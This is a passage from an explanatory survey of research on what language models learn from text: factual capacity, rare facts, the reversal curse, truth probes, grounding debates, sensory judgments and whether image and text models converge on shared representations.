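The city of work adds no information because the employer determines it. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one person's details took up around 23 parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimated to be more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The 90 billion bits of structural information that Finzi and colleagues estimated for a trillion tokens of text would fill 45 billion parameters. However, their figure includes grammar and everything else a model learns.

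To store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a model had to train on each fact about 1,000 times, in any wording. A model that trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Storing each parameter with 8 bits of precision did not reduce the capacity, but 4 bits of precision reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Later work has raised the estimate, but the number of parameters still limits how much a model can store. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a 2025 figure of 3.6 bits per parameter and asks whether the limit still applies to newer models. On many reasoning tests, a small model from 2026 matches a far larger one from 2023. But a university's founding year is one of about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits however well the model reasons.

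Li tested models with published sizes between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,311 questions, ranging from the well known to the very obscure. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). At a given size, newer models were more accurate by only 0.13 percentage points per month, which is indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had improved as quickly as reasoning, the gain would have been about 1.3 points per month.

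Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which makes the test's link with model size look more consistent than it is. This filtering should have less effect on the comparison between older and newer models of the same size. If the result holds, developers can make models reason better without making them larger, but models need more parameters to store more obscure facts.

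### Facts that few people write about

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

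People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the obscure questions, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to certain questions, and it did much worse on the questions that had originally had many such documents. Their counts of relevant documents are rough, since only a third of the documents they checked contained enough information to answer the question.

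Collecting more of the web would not help models much with rare facts, because facts that are rare in one web dataset are usually rare in others. The number of documents relevant to each question had a rank correlation of at least 0.87 between any two of the five datasets compared. A larger model would help, but extrapolating from the BLOOM models suggests that it would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts accurately.

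That forecast varied only the size of the model, not how often it was trained on each fact, and the best models can now recall many more obscure facts. Li has long asked new models about a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up its puzzles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real puzzle titles from one year, and by April 2026 several models could name puzzles from different years. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents with the question reduces the problem, and chatbots now routinely do this by searching the web.

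The number of mentions also affects the form in which a model stores a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. They approximated the model's computation for each relation with a single linear formula:

o ≈ W × s + b

Here s is the representation of the subject, say Miles Davis, and o is the representation from which the model predicts the answer, "trumpet". The researchers calculated W and b from eight examples and used them to edit the representations of other subjects, for instance to make the model predict that Miles Davis played the guitar.

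These edits worked over 90% of the time once the subjects and answers in a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for one with 6 billion and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion. It didn't matter whether the model reached that number early or late in training. How often a subject and its answer occurred together predicted success better than how often either occurred on its own.

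This correlation comes from only three models and may not hold for others. It does suggest that a linear probe will underestimate how many obscure facts a model has learned. A model may be able to answer a question about a rarely mentioned fact without storing it in the uniform way that probes and edits rely on.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has stored a fact may be able to recall it only when the question presents its parts in the same order as the training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented celebrities. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes it, they trained a model on sentences such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Given the description, the model was no more likely to produce her name than a random name.

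Next-token prediction explains much of this. When the model reads "Daphne Barrington", it hasn't seen the film's title yet, so training teaches it to predict the title from the name but not the name from the title. In the biographies experiment, the model stored facts with the person's name, which fits this explanation. A model that has the sentence in its prompt doesn't have this difficulty, since it can look back at both the name and the title.

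The training method matters as well as the text. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on one version of the test, while Llama scored 0%. But filling in blanks does not always help. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained BERT-like models, which also learn this way, on their set of biographies, the models could retrieve almost no facts longer than a single word.

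In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact. This made the models far better at questions that reverse the order in which the text states a fact. The researchers argue that models trained on even trillions of tokens of ordinary text still struggle with such questions, because most facts are rare. Thousands of writers have mentioned that Paris is the capital of France, so that fact appears in both orders, but a fact that only one person has written down usually appears in one.

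### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

These conditions don't depend on whether a claim is true. A false claim meets all of them if people repeat it often, in varied words and in both directions. If the training text also contains the true claim, something else must lead the model to favor the true one.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether next-token prediction leads models to separate true statements from false ones. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each given once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type followed a single false rule.

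It is easy to exaggerate a model's preference for the truth in such a test. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a problem a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among ten wrong ones. The right answer beats each wrong one by 50% to 5%, but the model has no preference for being right. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that his program could have produced:

share = P(right answer) / [P(right answer) + total P(wrong answers)]

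A model that only reproduced how often right and wrong solutions occurred would score 50%. He later trained larger models of a newer design and tested them on problems that were not in their training data.

| Errors in the training text | 86 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| Chosen according to one digit in the problem | not tested | 43.7% |

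The models chose the right answer somewhat more often than random errors, but no more often than answers that followed a consistent false rule. The smaller model's 48.8% for the false rule is partly due to length, since wrong solutions were slightly shorter and therefore more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the figure was 49.3%. If Krestnikov had compared each right answer only with the one error in the training text, the smaller model would have seemed to choose correctly 87% of the time.

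He had expected models to favour the right answers because rules of arithmetic take less space to store than a list of random mistakes. But a false rule that required more stored numbers did not lose more probability, and he withdrew his earlier claim that it did. The result seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In the last row of the table, each wrong answer depended on one visible digit, so a model could learn which error to expect. The right answer then fell below 50%, though that might partly reflect less confidence in the arithmetic.

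The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct. It did worse than the right answer, which got 55.6%. The correct steps in the rest of the solution may have helped, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

The frequency of each kind of solution also mattered. When solutions with the consistent false rule were four times as common as correct ones, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, though correct solutions made up only 20% of the text. In ordinary prose, too, models did not prefer true text to consistently false text. These models were trained on a mixture of real Wikipedia paragraphs and copies in which, for instance, "France" was always replaced with "Japan" and "Paris" with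 "Tokyo".

These are small models of a narrow subject, but the results are close to Mohri and colleagues' simple assumption that an answer's probability is its share among similar passages. Independent mistakes weaken the right answer less than one would expect from their number, but this doesn't hold for a mistake that everybody copies from the same source.

### Clues from the source

Krestnikov deliberately made the right and wrong solutions look alike, but in real text the style often gives clues about accuracy. A page about vaccines with references and careful wording is more likely to be right than one that promises to reveal what doctors are hiding, and a model that distinguishes the two styles can predict both pages better.

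Allen-Zhu and Li found that labeling useful text helps models store the facts in it, even if the models aren't told what the label means. Junk text in the training data reduced the amount of knowledge models stored by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when the same special token preceded every useful passage, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia. The models presumably learned that facts after the token tended to recur and were worth storing. If a website kept repeating the same false claims, models could likewise learn to store what follows its address.

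In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed that models group writers into types, including one whose members tend to be right and share other features, such as a formal style. They found that a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be truthful before the model produced it. Training a model to answer truthfully on some topics also made it more truthful on others, as we would expect if the training moved it towards a type of writer instead of teaching it individual facts.

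In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) got a model to separate true statements from false ones with even less structure in the training data, where true statements simply tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Suppose half of all writers are always right and the other half choose at random among eight wrong answers. A model that can't tell them apart gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer 1/16, for an average loss of 2.5 bits. If it can tell from an earlier statement which kind of writer it is reading, its loss is 0 bits for the reliable half and 3 bits for the others, or 1.5 bits on average.

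To gain that bit, the model must already have learned whether the earlier statement was true. Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer transformer learned in this order, first memorising individual facts and only later developing a direction in its representations that separated true statements from false ones.

Their explanation and Joshi's are compatible with Krestnikov's results, because both rely on clues that he removed. Under both explanations, the clues mislead the model when careful, formal writers all make the same mistake.

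### Probes for truth

Large models have directions in their internal representations that separate true sentences from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found them in Llama-2 using simple statements, such as which country a city is in. A probe fitted to one topic often worked on another. When they shifted a false statement's representation along the direction, the model became more likely to label the statement as true, and the reverse shift made it more likely to label a true statement as false.

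Word associations are an obvious rival explanation, since *World Properties without World Models* found that they account for a lot in other cases. Averaged word embeddings identified which of twelve emotions a character felt in 41 to 51% of stories that never named the emotion, compared with 8% for a uniform guess. But this method would fail on a well-designed test of truth, in which every city and every country appears equally often in the true and the false statements. A linear probe on averaged embeddings scores a sentence by adding up a score for each word, so true and false statements would get the same score on average. A probe that separates them is therefore responding to how the words combine.

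A probe that separates true statements from false ones may still be responding to which words usually go together. Negated sentences can test for this, because "Paris is not in France" is false even though the two names often appear together. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two older kinds of truth probe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), and found that probes that did well on ordinary statements failed on their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found some other property that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences.

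Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a more hopeful explanation. They found two directions, one that tracks truth in all sentences and another that tracks it in affirmative sentences but has the opposite sign in negated ones. A probe fitted only to affirmative sentences, where the two agree, may rely on both, and they then cancel out in negated sentences. A probe fitted to both kinds of sentence separates the two directions and generalises much better.

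This answers the objection about negation, but not the one about coincidence. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that a method for finding truth without labelled examples could instead detect the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. A direction that tracks what a well-informed writer would say would pass every test described here, including negation, because well-informed writers don't write that Paris is not in France.

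### Truth, consistency or reputation

For most statements, there is no practical difference between being true and being what writers agree on. People who look at the same bridge tend to describe it the same way, while those who get it wrong tend to make different mistakes. Agreement between independent writers is therefore evidence that a statement is true, and so is a writer's reputation for being right. On the exam topics that Mohri and colleagues searched for, nearly all the web pages that took a side supported the correct answer.

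When truth, consistency and reputation conflict, the evidence favours the view that models follow consistency and reputation. Krestnikov's models showed no preference for correct arithmetic over a consistent false rule, and both explanations of how truth directions arise depend on models sorting writers or passages. Next-token prediction doesn't reward a correct answer when the text is wrong. Further training can reward correct answers however many web pages disagree, at least in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check them.

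The clearest test would use an error that experts once shared, such as the map of the tongue that textbooks printed for decades, with separate areas for sweet, sour, salty and bitter tastes. Researchers could train a model only on text from before the correction, fit a truth probe to uncontroversial statements and apply it to the map's claims. If the probe classified them as true, it would be tracking what reliable sources said. If it classified them as false, the model must have drawn on evidence elsewhere in the text, perhaps in what cooks and winemakers wrote about taste.

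## What text leaves out: perception, action and reference

Cooks and winemakers have written a lot about taste, but a model trained on all of it has never tasted anything. Whether such a model can learn what "sour" means depends partly on what counts as meaning, which philosophers and linguists dispute. Psychologists have instead measured how closely models' judgments about colours, sounds and movements match people's.

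### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Form is whatever we can observe of language itself, such as letters or sounds. Meaning, in their definition, is the relation between an expression and what a speaker can use it to get across. Their argument has three premises:

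- What speakers want to get across concerns things outside language, such as a door that somebody wants open.
- A language model's training data contain only form.
- Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out how it relates to things outside language.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which they supported with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and learns to predict their replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how well it works, the octopus can only send vague encouragement. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer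 because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller tried the plea for help on GPT-2, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears because people have written so much about them. The octopus was therefore a poor guide to what later models could do, although it had only two people's messages to learn from. The claim about meaning is harder to refute. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe what the octopus would still lack. If it had to pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, knowing which words accompany "coconut" wouldn't help. It may have read that coconuts are brown and hairy, but it can't recognise brown or hairy things either.

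### What a learner can infer from assertions

Bender and Koller also imagined a model that reads computer code but never sees a program run, and doubted that it could learn what programs do. But programmers write tests into their code, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which stops the program unless x equals 3. Programmers usually expect their tests to pass, so a model could infer from many such lines how variables work.

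In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner can learn from such assertions. Their hypothetical learner can make unlimited queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a correct answer. It succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that shows which ones are equal.

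This is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. For "2+6", the learner goes through possible strings, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at "8". For "5+3", it stops at the same string, so it can identify the two sums as equal without any other knowledge of the number eight.

But a variable can have different values in different programs, just as "she" can refer to different people. The researchers built a set of languages with a function that tests whether n is less than M, where M is a number the learner doesn't know and may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about every n up to 1,000 and always been told yes. M could be 1,001 or infinite, and the learner can't tell which. However many questions it asks, some value of M would make it wrong about a larger n.

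The proof shows that assertions are sometimes insufficient, but the difficulty is not limited to text. A programmer who ran the function for every n up to 1,000 without looking up M could not tell either. The learner fails only because it has to be right about infinitely many cases. If n never exceeds a million, it can learn all it needs to know about M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder to learn than code.

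### Entailment in word probabilities

Prose contains few assertions of equality, but it may contain clues to other relations between sentences. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", because the second sentence must be true if the first is. Speakers who avoid redundancy would seldom add the second sentence to the first, but they might add "One is orange". A model that predicts which sentences follow which would then contain information about entailment.

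Merrill and two other colleagues had turned this idea into a test in 2022. For two sentences x and y, it roughly amounts to

score ≈ log₂ [P(y after x) / P(y after y)]

If x entails y, then y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself, so the score should be about 0. If "One is orange" is 1,000 times as likely after "I have two cats" as after itself, the score is about 10, which indicates that "I have two cats" does not entail "One is orange".

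*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama-2, using pairs of sentences for which it was known whether one entailed the other. On general collections of sentences, the score distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and it did so more accurately for models that were better at predicting text. But entailed sentences had higher scores than others, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

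People are more redundant than the theory had assumed. In a sample of Wikipedia, 0.24% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, compared with 1.88% in a collection of news articles. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences in every 100,000. Most of the real examples repeated a point or summed up an explanation, as when a reviewer ends a list of complaints about some oysters by saying they were disappointing.

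Form therefore contains some information about logical relations, contrary to a strict reading of the third premise. But how that information appears in text depends on writers' habits. The test worked in its original direction for sentences built with "and" and "or", so a researcher needs some labelled examples to know how to interpret the score.

### Relations between concepts, and words that refer

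Piantadosi and Hill reject an earlier premise of the argument, that reference determines meaning. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object, and even the meaning of a concrete term such as "postage stamp" doesn't depend much on the objects we have seen. We would accept a stamp that was made of glass or existed only online, as long as somebody paid for it to have a letter delivered. On this view, its meaning lies mostly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery. A model can learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the movements of the moon.

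They treat reference as one optional part of a word's meaning and accept that the octopus lacks another part, knowledge of what coconuts look like. Their view makes meaning a matter of degree, so a model can have most of the meaning of "treaty" and much less of the meaning of "sour".

The same web of relations may fit more than one set of things. A map made from word counts, for example, doesn't show which way is north. A few fixed points are enough to orient such a map, and the same may be true of concepts. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave language models a few examples linking words to a non-linguistic domain. The models could then align other words with that domain. This suggests that text provides most of the structure, but that a learner also needs some examples from outside text. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes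 a similar point about theories that define meaning by inference, which also need sentences such as "this is a cat" to connect language to what speakers perceive and do.

Philosophers have also questioned whether a speaker needs any contact with a thing to refer to it. Many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. These people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others in a chain that leads back to him. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to things in the same way, because its training text comes from a community that uses those words to refer.

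In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière set a stricter standard. An internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and the system has kept the state because it carries that information. They argue that some language models meet this standard, especially after training on human feedback. If people reward a model for correct answers about Copenhagen, the states that produce those answers persist because they match the real city. They also hold that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

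These arguments make reference fairly easy to achieve. The person who is wrong about Peano still refers to him while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model's word "sour" could likewise refer to sourness even if the model had no idea what lemons taste like. So whether models refer is a separate question from how much they miss. Even before ChatGPT, researchers were divided on the broader question of whether models can understand language. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could do so in some non-trivial sense.

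### Colours, sounds and people born blind

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly. They matched better for warm colours than for cool ones, perhaps because people talk about warm and cool colours differently.

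Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and timbres (the qualities that distinguish a violin from a flute). The models received every item as text, with colours given as the codes that web designers use. Their ratings correlated with people's for all six. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart are close together despite their very different frequencies.

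Codes and numbers make this test easier in some cases, because a model can judge that two sounds are similarly loud by comparing their decibels. But comparing frequencies alone wouldn't make notes an octave apart seem similar, so when a model judges them similar, it must be drawing on something people wrote about music.

People who were born blind also learn about colour without seeing it. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people, 55 in all. The participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially about everything except colour. This would be surprising if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest property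 to put into words.

The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Somebody who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur, but nobody can infer that a flamingo is pink from other facts about it. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and other colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. For example, both groups expected two bananas to have the same colour more often than two cars, and gave similar reasons.

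A language model is trained on far more sentences about bananas than anybody hears, so it can learn arbitrary colours from direct statements, even rare ones, and infer the rest. Blind people also have touch, hearing and a body, so their success doesn't show that language alone would be enough.

### Smelling a flower and kicking a ball

The largest comparison, by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), covers far more than colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* used ratings of 4,442 words from two earlier surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the 18 scales covered things like emotion, size and how easy a word is to picture. Six measured how much people experience a thing through a given sense, including sensations inside the body, and five covered actions with a given part of the body, such as the foot or mouth. GPT-3.5,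 GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the same words from the same instructions, four times each.

People disagree with each other too, so the researchers checked how often a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agreed:

| Scales | Comparisons (4 models × number of scales) | Model agreed about as well as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of picturing and similar | 28 | 16 |
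| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. An earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues' *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives correlations with people's average ratings for the two OpenAI models:

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 7 scales outside the senses and movement | 0.64 | 0.77 |
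| Median of the 11 scales for the senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Good or bad | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on images as well as text, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight. In the published version, how closely a scale relates to sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM, which was also text-only. Xu and colleagues suggest that images helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found no special improvement in GPT-4's judgments of colour.

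Another result makes the explanation look even less certain. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, which also accepts images. Its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's. They then trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on other words. For each pair of words, they measured how similar the two words' ratings were across all the senses and movements. The match between the model's similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

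The couple of thousand ratings didn't include the new words, so the model must already have represented much of what those words have in common with the rated ones, and learned from the ratings how to report it. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58. Those ratings covered only the senses, but the match for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. A low score on a first attempt therefore exaggerates how much a model is missing. Training on multiple-choice-style questions about the senses helped much less, so the format of the task matters a great deal.

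### What models mention without being asked

Models can rate a word's connection to emotion fairly well, but they seldom mention emotion when asked what the word brings to mind. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". A program sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. Compared with people, the models listed more word associations and fewer feelings.

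The researchers also checked whether models and people gave the same kinds of answers for the same words. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably better. The participants in the original study spoke German and the models answered in English, but a second experiment with 236 abstract words had a similar result (0.33 for the best model, compared with 0.91 between people).

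When the models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch and emotion, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better. So the models can give most of the information when asked for it. People usually write about justice to define it or argue about it, and the models' unprompted answers may reflect that. Those answers may also reflect later training as assistants, so the experiment doesn't show that text alone causes the difference.

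A prompt can also change a model's representations. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung told text-trained models to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described. Telling the models to see made their representations more similar to those of an image model, and telling them to hear made their representations more similar to those of an audio model. The models were given no picture or recording, so the added similarity must have come from text.

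### Learning to see from text

If text contains much of the structure of the visible world, a model trained on it should need fewer images to learn to see. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Junlin Han and colleagues (2025) studied this by training language models on different mixtures of text, connecting them to a network that converts images into numbers, and training the combined models on a comparatively small amount of visual data.

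Models reasoned better about images when they were trained on more code, mathematics and academic writing, and they kept improving as the amount of such text grew. Their ability to recognise what was in an image depended more on the image network and the visual training, and it benefited from a broad mixture of text rather than any one kind. Descriptions of how things look were essential, but a small share of them gave most of the benefit. Models thus seem to learn from text how to use visual information more than how to extract it.

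The opposite experiment tests what images add to a model's knowledge of text. In *More Than Seeing* (October 2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of documents that combined images with text. One model in each pair received the images. The other received the same documents with a blank in place of each piece of an image, so both read the same words in the same order. This isolates the effect of images much better than comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 does.

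Blanking the images changed the loss on ordinary text by 0.006% on average and never by more than about 0.13%. The two models in each pair also had similar average scores on 15 general tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. These results agree with Tong and colleagues' finding that adding video hardly affected how well a model predicted text.

But training with images did improve spatial reasoning, even on text-only tests, where the largest model scored 44.3% when trained with images and 39.9% without. The advantage was most consistent for locating objects, following routes and planning how to rearrange things. In one test, which asks for a series of moves that will stack blocks in a given order, the model trained with images succeeded 27.6% of the time and the model trained without them 21.0%.

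The average loss can hide a difference like this, because few words in ordinary text depend on knowing which block is on top. The advantage also varied, at about 1 point for two of the smaller sizes and 4 points for the largest, though chance may account for some of the variation because there was only one pair of models at each size. Scale mattered far more than images did. The models without images improved from 15.1% at the smallest size to 39.9% at the largest, so they learned most of their spatial reasoning from words.

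### Unwritten facts, coarse words and practice

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that no amount of text can replace physical experience. Two people can play Othello entirely with pen and paper because the list of moves completely determines the board, but sweeping a floor requires physical action, and nothing guarantees that a description determines the physical situation behind it. Spiegel suspects that language models learn an elaborate grammar instead of a model of the world. For example, a model can reject "The fridge is in the apple" using only a rule about which nouns can go inside which others.

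But a rough size for each noun takes up far less room than a separate rule for every pair of nouns, and a model's capacity is limited, so training favours learning the sizes. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that word embeddings place things on scales from small to big and from safe to dangerous. A model with a size scale can also reject pairs it has never read about, such as a piano in a teacup.

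The contrast between symbols and physical reality also groups together several problems that have different solutions. Some facts are missing from text because nobody writes them down, often due to reporting bias. People could put most of these facts into words if asked, as participants did when they rated how much they use their feet to experience a ball. The training on ratings suggests that a small amount of the right text can make a large difference.

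Text also leaves some things out because words are too coarse. "Red" covers many shades that people can tell apart, and English has few words for smells. More sentences with the same words won't supply the distinctions. But text can be more precise than ordinary vocabulary. A six-character colour code distinguishes 16.7 million colours, more than people need. Engineers can write such codes because they agreed on a scale for colour and have instruments to measure it. A model would need a chemical analysis or a sensor to learn how a particular old book smells.

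Physical skill is different again, because the learner has to learn from the results of its own actions. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left has to steer left, by an amount that depends on the bicycle's speed and lean. Symbols can represent what happens, since a book can state the rule and a robot could record every angle and force as numbers. But a learner makes its own mistakes, and a record of a skilled rider contains few examples of how to recover from them. The taxi models trained on the shortest routes had the same weakness when a detour took them off course. Films of expert cyclists would also leave out the falls, so adding video to a model's training doesn't necessarily solve this problem.

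Xu and colleagues suggest that the models scored low on movement because people seldom describe movements and because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. Their ratings can't fully separate these two explanations, and they don't measure skill, since someone who has never ridden a bicycle can still rate cycling as something people do with their legs. A better test would give two robots the same body and control network, but connect only one to a model trained on text. If that robot needed far fewer falls than the other to learn to ride, it would have learned something useful about balance from text. If it needed about as many, what people have written about cycling would be little help with the part that takes practice.

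## Whether models trained on images arrive at the same representations

A model trained only on photographs may have processed thousands of pictures of lemons without ever receiving the word "lemon", while a model trained only on text has the word but no pictures. If both place lemons close to oranges and far from tennis nets, that arrangement probably comes from the world that the photographs and the text are both about, and text is just a convenient way to learn it. If the arrangements differ, each kind of data shapes the representations differently, and what language models learn depends more on how people write. Vision needs more training data than language does, but the two kinds of model could still arrive at the same representations.

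### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that models recover more of the reality behind them as they get larger and train on more varied tasks.

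The theoretical argument applies pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of co-occurrence behind word embeddings, to photographs as well as text. Suppose the world is a series of events, each with exactly one photograph and one sentence. Two photographs then occur close together as often as their matching sentences do, so photographs and sentences have the same PMI table. Models that learn like word2vec reproduce this table, so an image model and a text model of this kind would learn the same similarities.

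This conclusion depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure, but points out that the assumption makes the tables identical from the start. In reality a caption can fit many photographs, and Huh and colleagues concede that a photograph can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their data contain the same information.

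"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks represented images more similarly. It also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. The vision models processed the images, the language models processed the captions, and the paper measured whether both represented the same items as similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations tended to match those of the vision models.

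### Counting shared neighbours

Comparing the vectors of two models number by number would be meaningless, because each model has its own coordinates. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each item, they found the k images whose vectors were closest to that of its image and the k captions whose vectors were closest to that of its caption. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

score = average over all items of (neighbours found by both models / k)

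Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2:

| Item | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball, orange | orange, tennis ball | 2 |
| Orange | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, tennis ball | 2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | racket, net | 0 |
| Racket | net, tennis ball | tennis ball, net | 2 |
| Net | racket, tennis ball | racket, tennis ball | 2 |

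The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. This is less impressive than it looks, because two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average with n items, which is 0.5 here.

Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours, so chance would have given a score of about 0.01. Their highest score was 0.16. They left open whether that score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

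### Why a larger collection is a harder test

In the example, the tennis ball is a neighbour of the lemon in the caption model only because the collection contains nothing closer. If we add a lemon tart and a yellow billiard ball, the lemon's nearest captions become those of the orange and the tart, while its nearest images become those of the two balls. The lemon's overlap falls from 2 to 0, although neither model has changed.

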